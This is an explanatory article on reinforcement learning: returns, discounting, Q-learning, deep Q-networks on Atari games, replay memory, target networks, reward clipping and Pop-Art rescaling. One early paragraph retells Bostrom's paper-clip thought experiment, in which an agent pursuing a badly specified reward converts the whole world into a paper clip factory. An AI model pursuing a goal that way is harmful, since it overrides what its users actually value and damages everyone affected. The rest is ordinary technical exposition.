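# Reward signals and value learning in deep reinforcement learning

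## What are reward, return and action value?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training aims to maximize the total reward over time. The rewards are the agent's only feedback; nobody labels the right action at each step, as people label photographs for an image classifier. A reward may also arrive long after the action that led to it. A chess program whose only rewards are +1 for a win and −1 for a loss gets zero for every move until the game ends.

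Many reinforcement learning methods deal with this delay by learning from experience to predict how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. They then choose actions by comparing these predictions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers makes the predictions, chooses the actions, or does both.

Two research communities use the phrase "value learning" for different problems. Here it means learning to estimate how much reward the environment will supply. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, it usually means finding out what humans value, so that a system can pursue that instead of a badly specified goal. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that illustrates the difference. An agent receives reward for making paper clips, and it turns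 the whole world into a paper clip factory because its user forgot to specify any constraints. The agent may predict its future reward perfectly, but it has learned nothing about what its user values. Engineers can connect the two problems by training a network on human judgements and using its output as the reward. The agent still has to estimate how much of this reward it will receive.

### States, actions and episodes

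The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a reward rₜ and arrives in a new state sₜ₊₁, which together make up one transition. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A single frame of a video game often lacks some of this information. For example, a still picture of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving. The state is therefore commonly defined as the last few frames together.

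An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, such as a finished game or an escape from the maze, after which the agent starts over. Some tasks, like controlling a chemical plant, have no natural end. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. For each state, it specifies either a single action or a probability for each action.

Rewards come from outside the agent, and a designer decides what they are. In a maze, for example, the designer might give −1 for every step before the exit, which makes leaving quickly the best policy without specifying a route. An observed reward is one the program reads directly from the environment, such as the change in a game's score after a move.

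### Return and the discount factor

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later ones usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. In an example from Murphy with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so the shorter route is better. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, while all rewards count equally when γ = 1. Setting γ to 1 is fine if every episode is sure to end. Otherwise the sum of rewards can grow without limit, and a discount factor below 1 keeps it finite as long as the rewards are bounded.

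Another interpretation of γ is the probability that the interaction continues after each step. Discounting by 0.99 is equivalent to assuming a 1% chance of stopping at each step, so the agent looks ahead about 100 steps. Not discounting has a drawback even in short tasks. In Murphy's example of a small corridor world, γ = 1 gives every action in every state the same value, because the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later. The values then no longer indicate which way to walk.

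The return has a property on which most of the algorithms rest. The return from now is the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after:

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

### State value, action value and the Bellman equation

A return belongs to one particular run. Chance in the environment or in the policy can make the next run from the same state turn out differently, so what an agent can usefully learn is an average. The state value Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when policy π chooses all the actions. The action value Qπ(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage,

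Aπ(s,a) = Qπ(s,a) − Vπ(s),

which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. It can be negative, and averaged over the policy's own choices it comes to zero.

An action's reward can differ sharply from its value. A queen sacrifice that forces checkmate four moves later brings a reward of zero when the player makes it, but its action value is close to 1. Action values are also more convenient than state values for making decisions. An agent with action values can simply take the greedy action, which is the one with the largest value, while an agent with only state values also needs a model of the environment to work out where each action leads.

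In a process with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy does as well as any other from every starting state. The action values of such an optimal policy, written Q∗, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q∗(s,a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′,a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and E averages over any randomness in the reward and the next state. The value of an action under best play equals, on average, the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The equation is well defined even though Q∗ appears on both sides, as Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning* for the matching equation in state values. Someone who knows all the probabilities and rewards can solve it by dynamic programming, which means putting any starting values into the right-hand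 side, reading new values off the left, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

### Learning values from experience

An agent in an unfamiliar game does not know the probabilities. It has only the transitions it has been through. Nearly all methods that learn values from such experience use an update of the same form:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

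The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards a number called the target. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the target. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton, 2019) describes the choice of target as crucial because it affects the bias and variance of the estimates and how fast they converge.

The most direct target is the Monte Carlo return. The agent plays to the end of the episode and adds up the discounted rewards that really came. If k rewards remain, the target is

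rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁

Every term in the return is an observed reward. However, the agent can't learn anything until the episode ends, and the return varies a lot from one run to the next because it sums many rewards that depend on chance.

Bootstrapping avoids the wait by replacing most of the sum with an estimate that the agent already has. The one-step target contains a single observed reward, followed by the discounted value estimate for the next state:

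rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)

This is temporal-difference (TD) learning, and the target minus the current estimate is the TD error. The agent can update after every step, even in a task that never ends, but any error in V(sₜ₊₁) carries over into the target for V(sₜ).

Between these two lies the n-step return, which adds up n observed rewards before it bootstraps:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

The n-step return is the one-step target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo return when n is large enough to reach the end of the episode. Longer returns depend less on the agent's own estimates and more on observed rewards, which are noisy. The best length depends on the task.

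### Q-learning

Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, a Cambridge PhD thesis, introduced Q-learning, which applies one-step bootstrapping to the Bellman optimality equation. In its tabular form the agent keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. After a transition from s to s′ by action a, with reward r, it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

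If s′ is terminal, there is no future reward and the term with the maximum is zero. The update replaces the Bellman equation's average over rewards and next states with one sampled reward and one sampled next state, and it replaces the unknown Q∗ with the current table. So r is the only reward observation in the target, and the rest comes from the table that the update is meant to correct.

Q-learning combined two largely unrelated lines of work. In the memoir *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls flying home from a workshop in 1987 with a paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson about a program that learned to balance a pole, and looking for a theory to explain why its algorithm worked. A 1962 textbook on dynamic programming in a company library had the theory, but it assumed complete knowledge of the environment, which left nothing to learn. Q-learning does the textbook's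 calculation incrementally, from experience in the environment.

Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, later noticed that the thesis's sketch of a proof did not establish convergence with probability 1, and in 1992 Watkins and Dayan published a proof that did. It requires bounded rewards and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each state–action pair must shrink, but their sum must be infinite, so that the estimates can move as far as they need to, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies away. The proof also assumes that the values are stored in a look-up table. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations, which include neural networks.

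### A chain of three steps

A very small example makes the difference between the targets concrete. The agent starts in state s₁. The only available action moves it to s₂, then to s₃, then out of the chain, where the episode ends. The three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. The true value at s₃ is therefore 1, at s₂ it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and at s₁ it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. All estimates begin at zero. The step size is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with the target outright. (Nothing in the chain is random, so there is no noise to average away and the step size need not shrink.)

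| Estimates after | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one-step updates, pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| one-step updates, pass 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| one-step updates, pass 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| three-step returns, pass 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With one-step updates in the order of play, the first target for s₁ is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, because the estimate for s₂ is still zero. The target for s₂ is zero for the same reason. The agent receives the reward only at s₃, where the estimate rises to 1. On the second pass, the estimate for s₁ stays at zero because it is updated before s₂, whose estimate then rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The estimate for s₁ rises to 0.81 on the third pass. A three-step return from s₁ gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 on the first pass. From s₂ and s₃, the episode ends in fewer than three steps, so the returns include only the remaining rewards and equal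 0.9 and 1.

On that third pass, the observed reward in the one-step target for s₁ is zero. The whole 0.81 comes from the table's estimate for s₂. That estimate depends on the estimate for s₃, which depends on a reward the agent saw two passes earlier. If the agent had stored its three transitions and processed them in reverse order, from s₃ to s₁, one-step updates would also have finished in a single pass.

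Murphy works through a version where the agent can also walk the wrong way, and the values of the forward action still fill in one state per episode, as they do here. The delay is easy to see in larger worlds. Watkins shows a half-trained agent on a 500-by-500 grid, where the learned values have spread only partway out from the goal, and calls the process "slow back-chaining".

### Exploration, and learning from another policy's experience

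The table entry for an action in a given state changes only when the agent tries that action there, so an agent that always takes the greedy action may never discover that another one is better. The simplest fix, though a crude one, is an ε-greedy policy, under which the agent takes a random action with probability ε (0.1, say) and the greedy action otherwise. Designers often lower ε as training goes on. Watkins writes that "reinforcement learning only provides half an algorithm", the other half being the control of exploration.

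Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next action according to the table, whether or not the agent takes that action. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it learns about one policy (here the greedy one) from experience gathered by another. An on-policy method learns the values of the policy that gathers the experience. SARSA, an on-policy method named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, differs from Q-learning in one term. Its target is r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. If the shortest route runs along a cliff edge and the agent's random actions sometimes send it over, SARSA will give that route a low value because it takes those falls into account, while Q-learning will value the route as if the agent were about to stop exploring.

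Off-policy learning lets an agent reuse old data, either from earlier versions of its own policy or from another system's logs. One-step Q-learning can do this without adjustment. Longer returns are harder to use this way because the second and later rewards depend on actions that the other policy chose. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting what follows each action after the first by π(a|s)/μ(a|s), where π is the policy being evaluated and μ is the policy that chose the action. The usual n-step form of Q-learning omits this correction, and Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton observe that it is not clear which policy's values it estimates when n is greater than 1.

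### From tables to neural networks

No table could hold an entry for every screen that a video game can display. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable weights, and in deep reinforcement learning the formula is a neural network. It takes in a state and puts out an estimate Q(s,a;w) for each action, where w stands for all the weights. Training reduces the squared TD error,

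[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′;w) − Q(s,a;w) ]²

by changing w a little at a time, over many transitions. The calculation treats the target as a constant and adjusts only the prediction, Q(s,a;w).

This resembles ordinary regression, except that the label contains the network's own output and so shifts whenever the weights do; Murphy describes the network as "chasing its own tail". Unlike an update to a table, which changes only one entry, an update to a network also changes its estimates for similar states. This allows the network to evaluate screens that weren't in its training data, but it also means that a mistake in one estimate can spread to others. Deep Q-networks, the best-known systems of this kind, learned to play Atari games with the help of extra mechanisms to keep the targets steady.

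Policy-gradient methods train a network that outputs action probabilities, making an action more likely if a high return follows it and less likely if a low one does. Returns vary for many reasons unrelated to the action, so learning from them alone is slow. A second network, the critic, therefore learns the state values V(s), often by TD learning. Subtracting the critic's estimate from the return gives an estimate of the advantage. If the critic predicts 5 and the return is 7, the estimated advantage is 2 and the action becomes more likely. A return of 4 would make it less likely, even though 4 is positive. The critic doesn't choose actions. With a Monte Carlo return, it serves only as a baseline, and its errors add noise without biasing the policy updates. With an n-step return that ends in the critic's own estimate, its errors become part of what the policy learns from.

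## How does a game score become a training target?

The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind built it to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) covered seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), published in *Nature*, extended the work to 49. The researchers trained a new network for each game, using the same design and settings. The program received the screen images, the list of available actions, the changes in score and a signal when the game ended.

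TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote in the early 1990s, was a forerunner of DQN. It learned by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level, using TD learning and a network with a single hidden layer. It estimated state values rather than action values, which works in backgammon because the program can use the rules to determine exactly where each move leads. Similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. According to Mnih and colleagues, many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead the program into a wide range of positions. Theorists also showed that Q-learning could diverge when combined with a neural network, and most of the field went back to linear formulas. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls a general view that neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, and writes that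 many Master's theses had confirmed it.

### From the screen to an action

An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels and refreshes 60 times a second. DQN converts each image to greyscale, reduces it to 84 × 84 pixels and stacks the last four images together. This stack is the state s, which goes into a convolutional network that slides small filters across the images to pick out local patterns. The 2013 network had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 256 units, and the 2015 network had three followed by a layer of 512 units.

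The final layer has one output for each action, which estimates that action's value. Some earlier designs took both the state and the action as inputs, so the program had to run the network once for every action. DQN computes all the values in one run, between 4 and 18 of them depending on the game.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose that for one screen the network outputs 3.1 for moving left, 4.0 for moving right, 3.6 for doing nothing and 3.5 for the fire button. The greedy action is to move right. DQN follows an ε-greedy policy, with ε falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training, so late in training it will nearly always move right on this screen.

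The emulator, a program that imitates the console, then repeats this action for four frames before the network chooses again. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so skipping frames lets the agent play about four times as many games in the same time. In 2013, the researchers used every third frame for Space Invaders because its blinking lasers were invisible in every fourth frame. The 2015 version removed the flicker by taking the brighter value of each pixel over two successive frames, and used four frames for every game.

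### From the score to a stored transition

After the action, the emulator hands back the next image and the change in the score. The modern version of this interface, which Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AtariBench*, set out, is a single function call. It takes the number of an action and returns a screen image, a reward, two flags for whether the run is over, and some extra information. If the ball breaks a brick and the score goes from 25 to 26, the reward is 1. If the ball is still in the air, the reward is 0. Nobody judges whether moving right was a good idea. (During training DQN records every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, whatever its size.)

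The agent's replay memory stores the transition: the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and whether the game ended. It holds the latest million transitions, which is about 18 hours of play at four frames per decision.

The transition the agent has just stored is usually not the one it learns from next. It draws 32 transitions from the memory at random, a set known as a minibatch, and computes a target y for each:

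y = r, if the game ended with this transition

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), otherwise

To find the maximum, the program feeds s′ into the network and takes the largest output. Suppose our Breakout transition comes up and the largest output for the next screen is 5.2. The current estimate for moving right is 4, and γ is 0.99, the value DQN used in 2015.

| What the emulator reported | Target | Error (target − 4) |
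| --- | --- | --- |
| reward 0, game continues | 0 + 0.99 × 5.2 = 5.148 | +1.148 |
| reward 1, game continues | 1 + 0.99 × 5.2 = 6.148 | +2.148 |
| reward 1, game ends | 1 | −3 |
| reward 0, game ends | 0 | −4 |

Each number estimates all the reward still to come, so an action that scored nothing can get a higher estimate, as in the first row, and one that scored a point can get a lower one, as in the third. In the first row, the agent has reached a screen from which the network predicts 5.2, more than the 4 it predicted a moment before. In the third row, the agent collected a point but can earn no more, so the estimate of 4 was three too high.

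### Reducing the squared error

Training changes the weights w so as to reduce the average squared difference between target and estimate:

L(w) = E[ (y − Q(s,a;w))² ]

Here E averages over transitions drawn from the memory. The gradient of L shows how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. With y held constant, it is

∇L(w) = −2 E[ (y − Q(s,a;w)) ∇Q(s,a;w) ]

and a step downhill on one transition changes the weights by

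w ← w + α (y − Q(s,a;w)) ∇Q(s,a;w)

with the factor of 2 absorbed into the step size α. This is the table update from tabular Q-learning with one extra factor, ∇Q(s,a;w), which spreads the correction over the weights according to how strongly each affects this output. Only the output for the action taken has a target. The outputs for left, fire and doing nothing receive no error from this transition, though they will shift a little because they share weights with the one that does.

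The 5.2 in y also came from a network. If the derivative ran through the target too, training could shrink the error of 1.148 by lowering the 5.2 as well as by raising the 4, which would pull the later estimate towards the earlier one. Other things being equal, the later estimate is more trustworthy, because one more step of the game has happened by then. Holding y constant means that training uses the later screen's estimate to correct the earlier screen's.

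In the 2015 version, Mnih and colleagues also limited the error in each update to between −1 and 1. All four errors in the table fall outside that range, so the two positive ones would count as 1 and the two negative ones as −1. The limit keeps a few badly wrong estimates from changing the weights too much, while each error still moves its estimate in the same direction.

### How much of the target the game supplies

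Only r and the end-of-game signal in the target are feedback from the game about how well the agent is doing. In the second row of the table, 1 point out of 6.148 is observed and the other 5.148 is a prediction. In the first row, the observed part is zero. The next screen is also observed, and it determines which prediction goes into the target, but the network has to estimate how good that screen is.

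Mnih and colleagues point out that the targets in supervised learning are labels fixed before learning begins. In DQN, the target for the same Breakout transition might change from 0.02 early in training to 5.148 in the middle and 7 at the end.

At first the weights are random, so the network's predictions are arbitrary. On each transition that has zero reward and doesn't end the game, the network trains towards 0.99 times another arbitrary prediction. Transitions that carry a reward or end the game pull the estimates towards the true values. These corrections then spread back through the states that lead to those transitions, as in the three-state chain, but a network also spreads them to screens that look similar.

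In Pong, a player gets 1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and no reward while the ball is in play. Mnih and colleagues plotted the trained network's values for each action during one rally. When the ball was heading for the agent's paddle, every action had a value of about 0.7. A little later, the agent had to start moving up to reach the ball. The value of "up" stayed high, but the value of "down" dropped to −0.9 because moving down would have lost the point. After the agent hit the ball, the values climbed towards 1 as the ball approached the far edge. Although every reward during the rally had been zero, the network had learned from other rallies what tends to follow such positions, and its predictions were accurate enough for the agent to choose which way to move.

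This method can't teach an agent to play if the agent never reaches a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple and earns the first points by picking up a key. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, count about 70 decisions between the start and the key. An agent acting almost at random will hardly ever complete such a sequence. Until it does, every reward in its memory is zero, so a network that predicts zero for every screen fits all its targets perfectly, even though the agent has learned nothing about how to play.

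So a small error doesn't prove that the predictions are good, and DQN has no held-out set of correct labels to check them against. Mnih and colleagues tracked progress in two ways. One was the average score per game, which fluctuated a lot because a small change in the weights can send the agent to quite different parts of the game. The other was the highest predicted value for each screen in a fixed set, averaged over the set, which rose smoothly. The smooth curve is easier to read, but it averages the network's own predictions, which could all rise together without being right.

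### Deciding when the game is over

Programmers have some choice in what counts as the end of a game. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and losing one often leaves the score unchanged, so the reward is 0. In our example, the target is 5.148 if the program treats the loss of a life as an ordinary transition, and 0 if it treats it as the end of an episode. The lower target strongly discourages the agent from actions that lose a life.

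The 2015 version took the second course in training. Mnih and colleagues used the emulator's count of remaining lives to mark the end of an episode, and they list this count among the few pieces of prior knowledge they gave the agent. Others have since stopped using it. In *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), Lintunen and Machado give their agent no information about lives and end an episode only when all the lives are gone.

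The interface's second flag marks runs that are stopped while the game is still going, which researchers often do after a fixed time. The agent could have kept scoring, so researchers usually keep the prediction in the target. A program that confuses the two flags will train the network to predict no further reward after a screen from which play could have continued.

### What the replay memory is for

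DQN stores transitions and reuses them, as Long-Ji Lin had proposed for robots in the early 1990s. TD-Gammon used a simpler method, learning from each transition as it came and then discarding it. Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for storing and reusing experience in DQN.

The first is data efficiency. Plain Q-learning uses each transition once, whereas the 2013 DQN algorithm draws 32 transitions after every step from a memory of a million, so each one comes up about 32 times on average before a newer one overwrites it. This helps most with rare events. An agent that has broken through the wall in Breakout only once can still train on that moment repeatedly, and later draws will use better value predictions for the next screen than the first.

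Another reason is that successive transitions are nearly identical. The agent makes about 15 decisions a second, and little changes on the screen between decisions. Thirty-two consecutive transitions would cover about two seconds of one game, and updating on them would fit the network to those two seconds at the expense of other situations. A random draw mixes situations from many games.

The last reason for using a large memory is that the network's current values determine what the agent does, and therefore what data it gets. If moving left has the highest value, most of the new data will come from the left-hand side of the screen. If a small change in the weights then makes moving right look better, the data will switch sides too. A network that learned only from the latest data could settle into a poor policy or swing from one policy to another. A large memory averages the data over many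 past policies, which damps the swings.

Replay trains the agent on old transitions, which come from policies it no longer follows. This requires an off-policy method, which is why the researchers chose Q-learning.

DQN samples every stored transition with equal probability, whether it shows the ball crossing an empty screen or the agent scoring its first point. The 2013 paper suggested that it might be better to favour the transitions the agent can learn the most from. Researchers are still studying when this helps. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, includes experiments with DQN on 56 Atari games.

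### What the target network is for

In 2013 DQN computed its targets with the network it was training, so the targets moved with every update. The 2015 version added a second network for the purpose. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, describe this target network as identical to the first except that its weights, w⁻, are copied over at regular intervals and stay fixed in between. The target for an ordinary transition becomes

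y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′;w⁻)

and the target for a final transition is still r.

In the first row of the table, the estimate is 4 and the target is 5.148. If a few updates raise the estimate to 4.5, they may well raise the next screen's best value too, say from 5.2 to 5.7, because the two screens look almost the same. If the target comes from the network in training, it is now 0.99 × 5.7 = 5.643. The error is then 1.143, almost the same as the original 1.148, and further updates may raise both the estimate and the target again. With a target network, the next screen's best value stays at 5.2, so the target remains 5.148 and the error falls to 0.648.

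Mnih and colleagues give this rise in neighbouring values as the reason for the target network. Between copies, the targets for the stored transitions stay fixed, so training is much more like supervised learning. An earlier method, neural fitted Q-iteration, was similarly stable but trained a new network from scratch in each of hundreds of rounds, which is too slow for large networks. Copying the weights makes runaway values less likely but doesn't rule them out.

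The drawback is that a newly discovered reward can't affect the targets for earlier states until the next copy. In the three-state chain, the value of 1 at s₃ would reach s₂ only after one copy, and s₁ only after another.

Using a fixed copy as the target network makes the guess in the target change less often. The guess is still a prediction, and the copy adds no information about whether it is right.

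The 2015 team tested the two mechanisms by training agents with every combination of them switched on or off, at three learning rates, for 10 million frames. They report that removing either one hurt performance. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) single out replay in *From Pixels to Actions*, writing that disabling it caused "a severe deterioration in performance".

### The early results

The 2013 agents trained for 10 million frames per game. These are their average scores, next to the better of two earlier learning methods that used hand-designed descriptions of the screen, and next to an expert human after about two hours' practice on each game:

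| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the earlier learners on all seven games and the human on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. The paper counts only six games as wins over earlier methods because, on Space Invaders, a program that evolved its strategies over many generations scored 1,720 in its best single game, compared with 1,075 for DQN's best. The evolved strategies always played the same way and relied on finding one sequence that happened to work, while one in twenty of DQN's actions was random.

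The human's lead is widest on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues attribute this to the long-range strategy these games require.

The 2015 DQN agents trained for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of game time. This counts only the frames on which the agent made a decision; the emulator ran about four times as many. The agents did better than the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. To compare games with very different scores, the researchers scaled each result so that random play was 0% and a professional games tester was 100%. DQN scored above 75% on 29 games, which they called a level comparable to the tester's, but it made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and cleared the bricks from above.

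### Atari agents since

Codesota's *Atari 2600* leaderboard lists Agent57, a DeepMind system from 2020, as the first to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in what had become the standard set. A later agent, MEME, reached the same result within 390 million frames per game.

DeepMind has since automated part of the design of the learning rule. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that replaces a formula like the squared error above. The network takes in an agent's predictions and the rewards, which still come from the game, and outputs the loss for the agent to reduce. It starts out as a random rule and is improved based on how well a large population of agents learns with it. The version trained on the 57 Atari games, Disco57, also worked in games it was not trained on. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), finding the best rule took about 600 million steps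 of experience per game, or 34 billion in all.

Agents trained on a single game also remain hard to beat at that game. Fu and colleagues compared such agents, trained with a policy-gradient method, with general-purpose models from early 2026 that accept images and text, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each run lasted 30 seconds of play, and the game paused while the model computed its response. The specialized agents came first on 14 of the 16 games for which they were available.

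Long stretches without reward are still difficult, at least for an agent that learns from one running copy of a game. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, draws its training data from a replay memory and computes its targets with a target network, as DQN did in 2015. It also learns skills, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, using rewards it generates itself, and can then choose a whole skill as a single action. On ten games chosen for their difficulty, its median score over 200 million frames was 69% of the human level, and it did better than earlier single-copy agents on Montezuma's Revenge. In Pitfall!, a jungle treasure hunt, it learned to cross holes and a deadly puddle but never finished with a score above zero.

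## What happens when the score is clipped, rescaled or discounted?

DQN often trains on a reward that differs from the change in score. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1, which is called reward clipping, but they tested the agents on the real scores. Discounting and the rules for ending an episode also change what the agent learns to maximize. Only some of these changes can alter which policy is best.

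### Why DQN clips rewards

Atari games use very different scoring scales. Winning a rally in Pong earns 1 point, while eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. The scale affects learning because a larger target produces a larger error, and the size of each weight change depends on the error.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, work out how strong this effect is. If a programmer doubles every reward, the true action values double too, and so do the targets and errors. Updates to the network's last layer then double. That is appropriate, because its weights have to be twice as large to produce outputs twice as large. In the earlier layers, however, the update contains the error multiplied by the last layer's weights. Both have doubled, so the update quadruples, although nothing about the game has become harder to represent.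 With rewards 100 times as large, the factor is 10,000. A step size that works in Pong could then wreck the network in a game with large scores, and one small enough for that game would hardly move the weights in Pong.

Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards so that they could use one step size for every game. Some earlier agents instead divided every reward by the size of the first nonzero one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that this assumes the first reward is typical of the game.

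Clipping can also help within a single task. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, a 2026 study of balancing tasks, capping the reward reduced the influence of rare, very bad moments on the critic and restored much of the performance where training on the raw reward had failed.

### What clipping costs

If a game only adds points, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores, with earlier scores counting for more, regardless of how many points each score is worth. Suppose that in Ms. Pac-Man the agent can either eat two pellets with its next two actions or eat a ghost worth 1,600 points with its next action, and the two routes are otherwise equal. With γ = 0.99, the pellets add 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 to the clipped return and the ghost adds 1, so the agent should take the pellets, even though they are worth a tiny fraction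 of the ghost's points.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example from Bowling. If an episode consists of one throw, clipping gives the same reward for knocking down one pin as for knocking down all ten, so every policy that knocks down at least one pin is optimal under clipping.

Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already 1, −1 or 0. In many other Atari games, scoring often is a good way to get a high total score. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore call clipping a good heuristic for Atari, but they point out that it relies on an assumption about the games that may not hold elsewhere.

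### How Pop-Art rescales the targets

van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called Pop-Art as a replacement for clipping. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It leaves the rewards alone and has the network learn values on a standardized scale. The last layer computes

n(s,a) = w·f(s) + b

where f(s) is the output of the layer before it, and w and b are the last layer's weights. The program converts this to an action value in game points with

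Q(s,a) = σn(s,a) + μ

where μ is a running mean of the targets and σ is their running spread (the standard deviation). Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the target y from the unclipped reward and the next state's value, both in points.
2. Update the mean, μ′ = (1 − β)μ + βy, and do the same for the average squared target, ν′ = (1 − β)ν + βy². The new spread is σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²). The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast these statistics follow new data.
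3. Change the last layer to w′ = (σ/σ′)w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′, so that every Q(s,a) stays exactly as it was.
4. Train the network towards the normalized target, (y − μ′)/σ′.

For example, suppose that μ = 0, σ = 10 and the network outputs 0.5 for some action, which gives the action a value of 5 points. A run of large targets then moves μ to 20 and σ to 50. If the output stayed at 0.5, the value would jump to 50 × 0.5 + 20 = 45 without any new evidence about that action. The third step changes the output to −0.3, which keeps the value at 50 × (−0.3) + 20 = 5.

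van Hasselt and colleagues showed why this step matters by training small networks to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones. Nearly all the answers were below 1,024, but one example in every thousand had the answer 65,535. Without the third step, each of these large targets changed μ and σ and so spoiled the network's answers for the small numbers. With it, the network learned much better.

The statistics also change before the weights do, so the first huge reward in a game increases σ before it can cause a huge update. With β = 0.0001, every normalized target stays within about 100 of zero, however large the reward.

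All actions share the same μ and the same positive σ, so the action with the largest n(s,a) also has the largest Q(s,a). Pop-Art therefore changes how the network learns the values without changing which policy is best.

### The 57-game test

van Hasselt and colleagues trained three versions of Double DQN, a DQN variant with a different way of choosing the next action in the target, on 57 Atari games. One version clipped rewards and errors, another clipped neither, and the last used Pop-Art instead of clipping. For each game they recorded the median size of the gradient during training. Leaving out the most extreme 5% of games, this size varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, by almost four with clipping, and by less than two with Pop-Art. No single step size could suit all the games when the gradients differed a millionfold.

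After 200 million frames, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4% of the gap between random and human play, but the scores changed a great deal on individual games:

| Game | Score with clipping | Score with Pop-Art |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 |
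| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 |

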